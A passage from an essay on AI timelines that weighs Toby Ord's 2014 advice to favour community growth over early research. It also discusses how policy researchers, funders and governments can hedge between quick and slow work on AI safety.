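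Slow projects can fail for ordinary reasons as well as because the technology arrives early. If an organisation has a 5% chance each year of collapsing or losing its purpose, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. On Ord's distribution, there is a 57% chance that the technology will not arrive in that time. A ten-year project needs both, and if the two are independent, the chance of both is only 34%. A founder who worries about AI timelines but never plans for a successor is ignoring a risk of about the same size.

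By Ord's threshold, transformative AI has not arrived, so no project has yet finished too late for it. The record so far therefore makes slow work look better than it is. Some projects have still missed smaller deadlines, such as the 2024 papers whose subjects newer models soon made obsolete.

#### Was the advice of 2014 right?

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett drew Effective Altruism Forum readers' attention back to Ord's 2014 essay, which favoured growth over early research. He asked them whether the community should have invested more in its own growth and less in research over the last decade.

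One person who replied argued for more growth. They thought the community still has less talent and power than large problems demand, and that several times in the past decade it had taken people and money away from efforts that were growing well. But they hesitated to criticise a decade that had been a marked success. Another suggested the community might have copied the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to leave well-paid jobs for more useful ones. A third based their answer on the view that people with short timelines influence the discussion more than their arguments deserve. These three replies are anecdotes, and people who use the forum are themselves products of the community's growth.

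Later events partly support Ord. The technology did not arrive in the twelve years after he wrote, so growth had time to produce results. The field is now short of people, especially those who can found and lead an organisation. Someone who joined in 2016 would now have ten years of experience, which a grant made in 2026 cannot buy. Ord recommended both money and experienced people as flexible resources, but money has turned out to be easier to find at short notice.

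But the result does not show that the field should have done much less research, because its growth over the past decade drew on early technical work. It also matters whom the field recruits. A respondent to the February survey thought most AI safety fellowships now work as internship programmes for AI companies, and wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could lead. A larger field in 2026 might still have lacked such people if it had grown by recruiting only students.

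The same advice may not be right today, even though it worked before. Ord now thinks the technology could be much closer than he thought in 2014, and a student recruited now may have little experience when it arrives.

### What individuals, funders and governments can do

The policy researcher can ask the people nearest to her problem what they are doing and when they expect it to matter. She should not switch to quick work only because she hears many appeals for it, or to slow work only because Ord thinks it underrated. If six groups are drafting reporting rules and nobody is working on what a ministry will need in 2033, she has a stronger reason to write her book than the general statistics can give her. But if the ministry has an opening now that nobody else can fill, the case for working on the rules is stronger.

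A funder can supply the missing data with little effort by recording, for each grant, the year it expects the first useful result and the year by which it expects most of the effect, then publishing the totals. If a few large funders did this, the data could cover most of the field's funding. The funders would also learn whether teams that say they hedge across timelines actually do so. Two- and three-year grants need particular attention, because a group building a field for 2035 may choose quicker projects if it has to show results before 2029. Funders could reduce that pressure by promising to judge renewals on steps the group can reach in time.

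The evidence supports governments doing more to prepare for early arrival while continuing to work on laws that take longer to come into force. For each law, a government should identify the dangers that would go unaddressed if the technology arrived before the law's duties began, and adopt a simple interim measure where those dangers are serious. It can also write the law so that the duties begin earlier if an independent body finds that AI has passed a stated threshold. Companies would keep the longer preparation time unless the body made that finding, and ministers would not have to start drafting during an emergency.
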